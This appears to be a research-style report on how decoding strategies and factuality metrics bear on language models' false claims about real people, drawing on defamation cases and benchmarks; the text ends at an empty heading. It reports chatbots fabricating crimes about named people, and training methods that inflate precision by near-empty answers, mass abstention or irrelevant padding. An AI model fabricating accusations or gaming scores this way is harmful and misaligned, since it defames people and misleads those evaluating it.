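# Decoding strategies as a safeguard against false claims about real people

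## How language models choose words and what they have said about real people

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule then picks one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers call the picking rule a decoding strategy, or decoder, and can change it without retraining the model. The same model can give different answers to the same question under different decoders.

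Chatbots have falsely said that named people faced embezzlement charges, committed sexual assault or received prison terms, and several of those people have sued. Changing the decoder is one of the easier remedies a developer could try, since it leaves the model unchanged. It is less clear whether this works. A useful decoder would have to reduce false claims about people and still produce answers worth reading.

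### From probabilities to text

The next-token distribution is the full list of probabilities over possible next tokens. Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding Decoded* that a language model produces only this distribution, which a decoder then uses to produce text. They judge that the decoder sometimes matters as much to the text's quality as the model does.

To illustrate what the common decoders do, suppose a user asks for a short biography of a little-known engineer, and the answer so far ends with "She was born in". A real model spreads probability over many thousands of tokens, but this invented example uses five: Leeds 0.40, York 0.25, Hull 0.20, Bath 0.10 and Derby 0.05.

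Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks Leeds every time it receives the same prompt. It considers only the next token, which can be a weakness. Beam search tries to fix this by keeping several partial answers at once, up to a limit called the beam width, and ranking them by the probability of the whole sequence. With a width of two, the search keeps Leeds (0.40) and York (0.25) and looks one token further. If the most probable token after Leeds has probability 0.50 and the most probable token after York has probability 0.90, the two-token sequences score 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. York now ranks first, and the biography names York if the search stops there.

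The alternative is to draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Plain sampling of this kind names Leeds in about 40 answers out of 100 and Derby in about five. Most chatbots sample in some form, usually after adjusting the distribution first. The best-known adjustment is temperature, a number T that reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

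Here p_i is the original probability of token i and q_i is the new one. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the new probabilities add up to one. With T = 1, nothing changes. With T = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared: 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, for a total of 0.275. The probability of Leeds rises to 0.16 / 0.275, or about 58%, while that of Derby falls below 1%. A temperature above 1 instead flattens the distribution. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

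Truncation works differently. It throws out the less likely tokens altogether, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and samples from those. Three rules for deciding what to throw out are in wide use:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the top and stops as soon as the running total passes p.
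- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

For the engineer's birthplace, the decoders give these chances of each town appearing:

| Decoder | Leeds | York | Hull | Bath | Derby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 40% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2, with the continuations above | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
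| Temperature 0.5 | 58.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Temperature 2 | 29.8% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 47.1% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 42.1% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.3 | 47.1% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 0 | 0 |

Top-k and min-p keep the same towns here because the min-p cutoff, 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, happens to fall between the probabilities of Hull and Bath. They differ when the shape of the distribution changes. If Leeds had a probability of 0.92, top-k with k = 3 would still keep two other towns, whereas min-p and top-p at these settings would keep only Leeds. If all five towns had probabilities near 0.20, top-k would still discard two of them, while min-p and top-p would discard none.

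Temperature and top-p also interact. A top-p of 0.9 removes Derby from the original distribution, but if the program first applies a temperature of 2, the top four towns add up to only 89.5%, so Derby stays in. An adequate description of the decoder therefore includes both settings.

The rules rearrange probabilities that the model has already computed, without using any information about the engineer. Greedy decoding is right every time if she was born in Leeds, but if she was born in York, it is wrong every time and plain sampling is right in a quarter of answers. An early pick also affects later ones, because the model computes each new distribution from the text so far, including the tokens already picked. Once the biography gives Derby as her birthplace, a school in Derby becomes more likely to follow.

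Developers use sampling chiefly because always taking the likeliest token makes prose dull and repetitive. Garces Arias and colleagues generated 2.2 million passages with seven open models, the largest of which had 11 billion parameters, and scored them for diversity, a measure that drops when strings of two to four words recur. Human writing scored 93.28. Sampling scored 93.27 at a temperature of 1 and 10.56 at a temperature of 0.1, and beam search never scored above 12.78. The models were small by current standards, and they were continuing news items, encyclopedia articles and stories, not answering questions. The researchers also did not measure whether the passages were true, so their results explain why developers moved away from strict decoders but not how much accuracy they gave up by doing so.

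Sampling matters for people's reputations because popular services answer the same question many times. If 10,000 users ask about the engineer, about 500 of them will read that she comes from Derby under plain sampling. The number falls to about 90 at a temperature of 0.5 and to zero under top-p at 0.9. A wrong birthplace does little damage, but a false claim of a criminal conviction with the same probability would also reach about 500 people under plain sampling.

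### What counts as a fabricated claim

In this report, a fabricated claim about a person is a false statement of fact, supported by no source, about an identifiable real person. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, found a mild example. In an article about replacing a *Harry Potter* actor with an AI version, a clickbait website quoted "Dr. Reuben Binns", of Cambridge, on whether robots can feel emotions. Binns could not recall speaking to the site. Binns and Edwards (2024) use the episode as the running example in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. They assume that a language model wrote the quotation but admit they cannot prove it.

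More serious examples often start from something real. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was the whistleblower in a foreign bribery scandal, but ChatGPT's output identified him as one of the guilty parties. Sources connect Hood with the scandal, but none supports the claim that he was guilty, so it counts as fabricated. Hood took legal action, which was widely reported as the first of its kind, but apparently dropped it in February 2024.

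Several other harms look similar but need separate treatment. A chatbot that discloses someone's home address or medical diagnosis may do serious damage, but if the information is correct, the wrong is a breach of privacy, and a more accurate model would not prevent it. A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood that a newspaper or website has already published. Lawyers may see little difference between repeating a falsehood and inventing one, since Binns and Edwards note that in English law a person who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its first author. The difference matters greatly for the study of decoders, because a falsehood that appears all over the training text may well be the model's most probable answer, in which case avoiding improbable tokens will not remove it.

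Confusion between two people with the same name is harder to classify. An AI system attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist to his namesake Jeffery Battle, a technology expert known as the "Aerospace Professor". The statement about the professor is false, but it has a source, which is about the other man. A fact-checker who looked up the name without checking which man it belonged to could easily pass the claim as true. Finally, a user may ask for a satirical sketch or a short story about a politician. If the answer is plainly labelled as fiction, it is not a claim about the politician's actual conduct, and the question of fabrication does not arise unless someone removes the label and passes the text on.

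### Three American lawsuits

Defamation law lets people sue over published falsehoods that injure their reputation. In the United States, public figures must also prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts developed these rules for newspapers and broadcasters, and since 2023 American judges have had to apply them to chatbots.

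*Walters v. OpenAI* began when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a passage saying that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had no part in that lawsuit, and the accusation was made up. He sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an article by the American law firm Haynes Boone, the court at first let the case proceed without giving reasons. On May 19, 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, which ended the case without a trial.

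The lawyer Nataly Tedone, writing for the media-law site Inforrm, lists three grounds for the decision, each sufficient by itself. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the passage as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any recoverable damages. Much of this depended on Riehl, the only person the false answer had reached. He knew ChatGPT's weaknesses, had seen repeated warnings and concluded for himself that the passage was false. To find out whether another decoder would have avoided the accusation, somebody would have to run Riehl's prompts through it many times and count how often the accusation came back.

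Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, alleges a much more persistent problem in his suit against Google. He first complained in 2023 about Bard, then Google's chatbot. His lawsuit lists 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife, who does not exist, that he was convicted of assault in 2001, and that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of this is true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

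It is easy to read too much into that ruling, because a motion to dismiss comes before any evidence and the judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true. In Delaware, where Starbuck sued, a claim survives this stage if success is merely possible. The complaint says that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own chatbot. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the chatbot a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on it for this number. Adams let the number stand because it might be right, which is enough at this stage, but it is very weak evidence of how many people actually read the claims.

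Four of the 22 listed statements place Starbuck at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, while only one mentions the shooting. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that an earlier suit of his, since dropped, concerned a Meta chatbot that had made the same false claim about the riot. An unlucky random draw is not a very convincing explanation for the same falsehood appearing in two companies' products. Both models may have learned an association from similar training text, or news coverage of the Meta dispute may have put Starbuck's name next to the riot often enough to affect the later answers. The shooting claim looks more like a one-off, but this is only a guess because the complaint does not record repeated runs of a single prompt.

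*Keene v. Google* concerns false statements in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of ordinary search results. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. He then agreed to work as a prison informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in return for a pardon. His conviction was later expunged, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling of September 14, 2026, by Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois. Durkin allowed the claims over the life-sentence statements to go forward, but not the claim over a statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking".

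Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements. The errors may come from confusing Keene with Hall, since their names appear side by side in the story. That would make them similar to the mix-ups described above, although the two men share no name. The same search, "Jimmy Keene net worth", produced three different statements about Keene. Random sampling would produce that kind of variation, but so would a change in the model or in the web pages the system had retrieved, and the court papers do not distinguish between these causes.

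Google argued in both cases that it warns users about mistakes. Neither judge would consider the warnings at this stage, because the complaints did not mention them and the facts were in dispute. Durkin also rejected the comparison with Riehl. In his view, a person who types a name into a search engine wants facts, and is in a different position from a journalist who asks a chatbot to draft something and gets several signs that the result is unreliable. If other courts agree, OpenAI's successful defence will be weaker when AI text appears without the user asking for it.

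What the companies knew may matter even more. Starbuck says that he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Keene says that he complained three times and got an apology each time. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of October 14, 2026 alleges that false Overviews kept appearing until late September 2026, including a repeat of the claim that he is serving life in Butner, North Carolina. These are allegations, and no court has so far found an AI company liable in any of the three cases. Still, they show why a low error rate may not reassure a company that has received a complaint. If enough people search for the name, a false claim that still appears in one answer out of a thousand will keep recurring, and each recurrence gives the plaintiff more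 evidence that it appeared after the company was warned.

The same variability makes it difficult for the person concerned to prove the harm. Tedone writes at Inforrm that users who enter similar prompts can get considerably different outputs, so it is hard to say how many people saw a given statement. A screenshot is evidence that the model gave an answer once, but not of how often it gives that answer.

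### The European duty of accuracy

European law offers another route that does not require showing that a reader believed the claim. The General Data Protection Regulation obliges organisations that handle personal data to keep it accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors, and individuals can demand corrections themselves. Binns and Edwards think these rights may protect people better than libel law, which focuses on paying damages after the event, and they raise the possibility that a claimant could even demand the deletion of an entire model. They concede that researchers are still working out whether developers can comply. A language model has no database entry for a person's criminal record that a developer could correct once, only numerical weights that produce different distributions for different prompts. Developers could more simply block a person's name, but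 Binns and Edwards expect such filters to fail some of the time. A promise to correct a false statement is therefore a promise about how often the model will produce it.

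## Counting false claims about people and the useful content around them

Measuring how often a model makes false statements about people requires deciding what counts as one statement and what counts as false. A chatbot's biography of a person can easily contain thirty separate pieces of information, some right, some wrong and some that nobody can confirm. Counting only errors is not enough, because a model that never answers makes no errors.

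### Scoring one biography

An atomic claim is a statement with one checkable piece of information. "She was born in Leeds in 1961" contains two, because the place can be wrong while the year is right. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues built FActScore, a program that splits a biography into atomic claims, compares each with evidence and reports the share that the evidence supports. This share is the biography's factual precision.

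FActScore's way of extracting claims works only for biographies. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers other subjects. It rewrites vague claims so that each makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name, and then drops claims irrelevant to the question. Yixiao Song and colleagues objected that this filter also discards many claims worth checking. Their program, VeriScore (2024), extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

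Precision does not depend on how much an answer tells the reader, so researchers often combine it with a measure of detail. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, define the scores as follows:

P = S / T

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and S is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. K is the number of supported claims that the researchers decide in advance is enough detail. Recall at K, written R_K, rises with each supported claim until there are K of them, then stays the same. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (S/T) and recall at K, so it is low whenever either of them is low.

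Suppose the invented engineer from earlier was born in York, and a model writes: "She was born in Leeds in 1961 and studied civil engineering in Sheffield. She designed two footbridges, taught at a technical college and retired in 2020. A court convicted her of fraud." This passage makes eight atomic claims. Old newspapers and a college website support five of them: her year of birth, her subject, the city where she studied, the footbridges and the teaching. Precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. With K = 10, recall is 5/10, or 50%, and F1@10 is 55.6%.

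The other three claims all count as unsupported, for different reasons. The birthplace is wrong, the conviction never happened, and the retirement date is right but nobody published it. Only the first two are fabricated, but all three count the same in the score.

Recall at K also doesn't account for which facts appear, so ten minor details would give the engineer's biography a full score even if it left out the bridges she is known for. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a recall score that gives more weight to important and relevant facts, and tests it on material that includes the FActScore biographies.

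### How precision can rise while the biography gets no better

A few changes to the engineer's biography have a large effect on the scores:

| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 5 | 3 | 62.5% | 50% | 55.6% |
| Her birth year and subject only | 2 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Original plus eight true statements about footbridges in general | 13 | 3 | 81.3% | 100% | 89.7% |
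| Abstention | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

The two-fact answer has perfect precision because it says so little. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual. One method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 0.4, yet average precision rose from 35.1% before the extra training to 37.4%, the highest in the comparison.

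An answer that makes no claims has a precision of zero divided by zero, so the evaluator has to choose how to score abstentions. Suppose the model also writes about a famous architect, and nine of its ten claims have support. Average precision over the two biographies is 76.3%. If the model instead declines to write about the engineer, the average rises to 90% when the evaluator leaves abstentions out and falls to 45% when they count as zero. Leaving abstentions out favored the released version of KnowRL, another of the five methods. On a set of 500 short factual questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But its refusals rose from 10% of the questions to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

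Padding is harder to notice because it improves every score in the table. The padded biography still contains the false conviction and adds nothing new about the engineer. Amatya and colleagues found the same behaviour in FactGRPO, a method that rewards a model mainly for the share of its claims that have support. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer earned 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. An answer about Rangi Te Kanawa moved on to the career of Kiri Te Kanawa, a famous soprano, and still earned 0.67. Roughly two fifths of the long answers from every model in the comparison that wrote at length contained true but irrelevant claims.

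A stricter decoder might make a model's answers shorter or vaguer, or make it abstain more often, and any of these changes could look like progress if precision were the only measure. A fair comparison therefore needs to include the numbers of supported and unsupported claims and the abstention rate.

Useful content can then be defined as the number of distinct, supported claims about the person in question, averaged over all the prompts, with abstentions counted as zero. A decoder keeps answers useful if that number stays about the same, and general remarks about footbridges add nothing to it. An abstention may still be the best answer when the model has nothing reliable to offer, but the reader loses information, and the count should reflect that loss. Single grades for quality tend to hide it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, includes instructions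 for an AI judge to rate correctness and informativeness together on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher grade on such a scale could mean fewer errors or just more detail.

### How much the scores depend on the scoring

Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training a model, not decoders. Every model in their common test used greedy decoding, so the results cannot show whether one decoder is better than another. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and scored about 490 biographies per method with VeriScore, which checked every claim against ten web search results. No method did significantly better than the original model, apart from FAITH, whose answers were tiny, and one small gain for FactGRPO. The scoring choices changed the results more than the training did, which shows how unreliable the measurement is.

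One such choice was whether to count irrelevant claims. When the researchers removed them, precision on biographies fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. On more general questions it fell by 11 to 15 points. These drops are probably too large, because the AI relevance judge often removed claims that belonged in the answer. Two human annotators checked its decisions and found that it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

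The source of evidence mattered more. The original model's precision was 35% when VeriScore searched the web, but 14% when the researchers used only the person's Wikipedia article. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model with web search but above it with Wikipedia. The ranking of two decoders could change in the same way if one produced more of the details that Wikipedia includes.

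Nearly all the people in this test have a Wikipedia article. For a private person with a thin public record, a checker would find no support for many true statements. Claims about private people are therefore the hardest to score, even though the law matters at least as much to them as to celebrities.

To check VeriScore's verdicts as well, two of the researchers separately labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed in 78% of cases on whether the web evidence supported the claim, which suggests the task is hard. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support in the search results. The researchers conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

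Because of this lopsided error, when a decoder produces fewer claims that VeriScore would reject, some of the claims it leaves out are probably sound. The audit itself is limited because its sample deliberately contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and its annotators judged whether the evidence supported a claim rather than whether the claim was true.

Even repeated scoring of the same text gives different results. Two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Scores also depend on the choice of K. For the same answers, the original model's F1@K on biographies was 0.442 with K set at 5 and 0.331 with K set at 29. A gain of one or two points for a new decoder is therefore weak evidence unless the same program scored both decoders, with the same evidence and settings, on enough people to average out the noise.

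### How often models fabricate about people

One way around the problem of evidence is to ask the person. Between April 2025 and February 2026, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, sent the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from several companies and marked the errors himself. He has no known namesakes and is not a celebrity, so his test is closer to the case of an ordinary professional than most biography tests are. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) refers to 29 models in its text but lists 33 in its full table.

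Thirteen of the 33 answers contained no errors, including those from GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six contained one or two errors, and the other fourteen had at least four. Grok 4 made nine, including awards the subject never won, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made ten or more. Newer models were not always more accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made four errors, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

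The results are encouraging about what good models can do, but they are not error rates. Monperrus collected one answer from each model, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it, so the table cannot show how often repeated answers would contain an invented award. He also counted mistakes without counting correct statements, so some models may have avoided errors by saying little. GPT-5 Nano, one of the models with no errors, gave the shortest answer, about an eighth as long as the one from gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure by his name, which Monperrus accepts as true, but that answer would not tell a reader where he works.

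He also tested whether AI judges could mark the biographies, by giving five models a list of known falsehoods and asking which of them appeared in each biography. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had made four errors when it wrote about him. Recognising a falsehood from a list is much easier than avoiding one. A judge with such a list cannot find errors that nobody has recorded yet, such as a newly invented accusation.

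PersonQA is OpenAI's test of factual questions about people. According to Techzine, the system card for GPT-4.5, the testing document OpenAI published with the model in February 2025, gave a hallucination rate of 19% on this test. The card for the later reasoning model o3 reported that it made more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones. As with the scores above, a model can become more informative and more dangerous to reputations at the same time.

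OpenAI's more recent figures are less helpful on this point. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and had another model search the web to find them. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It reports how often a new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The second measure is close to what a person like Keene would want to know after a complaint. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor on both, but OpenAI warns that it picked difficult cases, so the rates do not represent ordinary use. The section does not mention PersonQA or separate errors about people from other errors.

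Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" for OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Without that number, or a separate figure for people, readers cannot work out from this section how often Astra invents facts about someone.

### A wrong birth year and an invented crime

Precision gives a false conviction the same weight as a wrong birth year, so a biography that falsely calls someone a criminal can score higher than one that doesn't. Suppose an editor deletes the birthplace and the retirement date from the engineer's biography but leaves the conviction in. Five of the six remaining claims have support, so precision is 83.3%. If the editor instead deletes only the conviction, five of the seven remaining claims have support, and precision is 71.4%.

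In the real cases, too, the invented quotation attributed to Reuben Binns and the false claim that Brian Hood was guilty of bribery would each count as one unsupported claim in an answer. Binns and Edwards call Hood's case more serious, and a court hearing a defamation claim would probably agree.

Some researchers have started to weight claims. *MAD-Fact* (2025) calculates a weighted precision in which each claim counts in proportion to its importance:

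P_w = (total weight of supported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

Importance here means how much a claim matters to a good answer, not how much it would hurt someone if it were false. An evaluator could add harm to the same formula. If the conviction has a weight of 10 and every other claim a weight of 1, the version with the conviction drops from 83.3% to 5/15, or 33.3%, while the version without it stays at 71.4%. That order looks right, but the weight of 10 is arbitrary, and adding true statements can still offset the conviction. Twenty true statements about footbridges would raise the damaging version to 25/35, which is again 71.4%. Damaging claims therefore need a separate count that true statements cannot offset.

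*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) is a rare attempt to measure the severity of errors directly. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and had AI judges grade each answer for severity, from 0 (correct) to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time. But by Wang's estimate, the number of serious errors fell by a factor of about 4.5 for each extra point of severity with DeepSeek, and by a factor of about 13 with Ministral. Two models with the same error rate could therefore pose different risks.

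The general point is persuasive, but the numbers are shaky. The AI judges often disagreed, and the ranking of models changed greatly when Wang used a coarser scale. The main result, differences in 85 of 210 pairs of models, supposedly rests on human ratings, but people rated answers from only 15 of the models, which make 105 pairs. The questions were also not about people's reputations, and every model used greedy decoding. Most importantly, the top score is for confident invention of any kind, so a made-up prize would score as high as a made-up prison sentence.

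Scales based on the amount of error have the opposite weakness, since they can underrate the harm of a single false claim. Under the truthfulness instructions in *Apertus 1.5*, the judge gives 4 out of 5 to a mostly truthful answer with a slight hallucination that does not affect the main points. A judge could reasonably give that grade to a long, otherwise accurate biography with one false sentence about an arrest, even though that sentence matters most to the person described.

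Biography prompts may also be a poor way to provoke accusations. None of the errors Monperrus describes is an accusation. Most concern dates, universities, research groups and software, and several, such as the invented awards, are flattering. The original model in the tests by Amatya and colleagues produced about 15.6 unsupported claims per biography, or more than 7,600 in all, but they did not sort these by potential harm, so the share that were accusations is unknown. Direct questions may be riskier. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes how ChatGPT sometimes made up a story about a crime when users asked what crimes a particular person had committed. That was an early version of ChatGPT, and current models may do better.

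Developers can test for this harm, as the checks before the release of Apertus 1.5 did for defamation of private people. Searches have found no experiment that holds the model and prompts fixed, changes the decoder and counts the damaging claims. The published decoder results on biographies mostly concern birthplaces, dates and careers. They may not carry over to accusations, because a question about someone's crimes gives the model a different next-token distribution from a request for a biography. A false accusation may be the most likely continuation of the question but a very unlikely continuation of the biography request.

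## What lower temperature and truncation change

The usual advice for making a language model more factual is to reduce randomness, either by lowering the temperature or by excluding more of the unlikely tokens. The reasoning is that if training has given the model mostly correct associations, the right name or date will usually be its most probable token, and randomly picking a different one can only make the answer worse.

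One badly sampled word can also cause errors in the words that follow. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), a study of factual errors in chatbots, illustrates this with pairs of sentence openings that differ by one word. Older men are more likely than older women to die of pneumonia, and ChatGPT completed the sentence correctly when the opening was about men. When the researchers changed "men" to "women", it wrote that older women were at greater risk. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

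Longer texts are more likely to contain an error. Suppose a biography has 30 places where a fact depends on one token, and at each of them the right token has a probability of 0.95 and a single wrong token 0.05. With plain sampling, about 79% of biographies (1 − 0.95^30) contain at least one error. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong token's probability drops to 0.28% (0.0025 / 0.905), and only 8% of biographies contain an error. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the wrong token. These results assume that the right token is the more likely one at all 30 places.

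### True sentences and repeated sentences

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, tested the advice on the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. They gave language models each page's title and opening sentence, then checked the next five sentences the models wrote against Wikipedia. The subjects included Princess Margaret and the gangster Whitey Bulger. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on news articles.

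An automatic fact-checker scored all the text, but it caught only about 6% of the false sentences. The results from human checkers, who read continuations of 200 prompts, are more reliable:

| Decoder | Repeated sentences | Supported sentences | Supported sentences, without repeats | Supported share of sentences that Wikipedia could confirm or refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 16.0% | 27.2% | 20.1% | 41.4% |
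| Greedy decoding | 35.6% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 42.2% |
| Beam search | 38.7% | 44.6% | 20.1% | 64.6% |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0% | 35.4% | 23.3% | 50.2% |

Beam search produced far more true sentences than top-k only because it repeated itself. When the prompt was about Princess Margaret, for example, it kept copying the introductory sentence it had started from. Without the repeats, the two decoders produced the same amount of supported material. Beam search still made fewer false statements, since a much larger share of its checkable sentences were true, even after the researchers removed the repeats. By this report's standard, it reduced errors and kept the useful content, but its text was so repetitive that few people would want to read it.

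Greedy decoding did much worse. The human checkers found it hardly more accurate than top-k, and its output contained fewer distinct facts. But the top-k setting was already very strict, keeping only two tokens at each step, so the comparison is weak evidence about the looser settings that chatbots use.

Massarelli and colleagues proposed delayed beam search, which samples the first token of each sentence from the 100 most probable and finishes the sentence with beam search. It produced more distinct supported sentences than the other three strategies. This suggests that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence, where the model is choosing a topic, than later, when it has to supply a name. The researchers suggest that a random choice inside a name can make the whole sentence false.

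### Tightening the cut-off within each sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, turned the same intuition into a rule. Their example is the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister." The first four words commit the model to nothing, and the error only arises with the father's occupation. Their decoder, factual-nucleus sampling, is a version of top-p in which p shrinks as the sentence goes on:

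p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting cut-off, λ is the rate of decay and ω is the lowest value the cut-off can take. After every full stop, t returns to 1. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.729 for the third. By the tenth it is about 0.35, and from the twelfth on it stays at 0.3.

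For the invented engineer, whose most likely birthplaces are Leeds (0.40) and York (0.25), the effect depends on the wording. In "She was born in", the town is the fifth token, so the cut-off is 0.59 and only Leeds and York remain. In "The engineer, who designed two footbridges, was born in", the town is the twelfth token, counting each word and comma as one, so the cut-off is 0.3 and only Leeds remains. A town at the start of a sentence gets the loosest cut-off. The rule is based on a rough guess about where facts tend to appear, regardless of what the sentence is about.

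Lee and colleagues tested the decoder with 16,000 prompts, half of them true statements and half false. They measured errors as the share of names, places, dates and similar items that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Diversity is the variety of four-token strings across ten continuations of the same prompt, and repetition measures how often the text ended in a loop. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and true prompts, the results were:

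| Decoder | Items missing from the article | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

With the lower floor, factual-nucleus sampling kept most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with far less repetition. Much of the reduction in repetition comes from restarting the cut-off at each sentence. With neither the restart nor the floor, repetition was 30.7%. Lowering p in ordinary top-p sampling also reduces errors, but Lee and colleagues found that factual-nucleus sampling produced fewer errors at the same level of diversity.

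Model size mattered at least as much as the decoder. With top-p at 0.9, the 530-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 33.3%, lower than the 1.3-billion-parameter model's rate with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding reduced the larger model's rate to 20.9%. The sentence about Witwer's father came from this largest model under greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause it.

The error measure also can miss false claims that damage reputations, because it checks whether a name belongs in the article, not whether the sentence is true. A sentence that confused the informant James Keene with the suspected serial killer Larry Hall could pass, since both names belong in the story.

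### When inventions replace repetition

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) looked at what a model writes when sampling keeps it from repeating itself. They asked for 25 answers to each of 95 trivia questions that had at most 15 correct answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Under greedy decoding, the open research model Pythia-12B usually listed correct answers, then made some up, then repeated itself.

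Raising the temperature reduced the repetition but produced more invented answers and fewer correct ones. The same pattern appeared with top-p sampling and in other models. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that correct answers are lost because sampling doesn't always pick the most likely token. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while plain sampling misses it about half the time.

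Reducing repetition at the risk of more false claims is a bad trade for the person described. A biography that says three times that someone is an architect is tedious, but it doesn't hurt the architect, whereas a made-up employer or offence might. Judging a decoder by how natural its text looks would also be a mistake, because the more fluent version may contain more false claims.

The same researchers generated biographies of 25 people at each of five levels of fame. For the most obscure people, larger Pythia models wrote more facts but also more made-up claims. The temperature was always 0.5, so these biographies can't show whether a lower setting would have helped obscure people, who have the most to gain.

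### Predicting where the model is too uncertain

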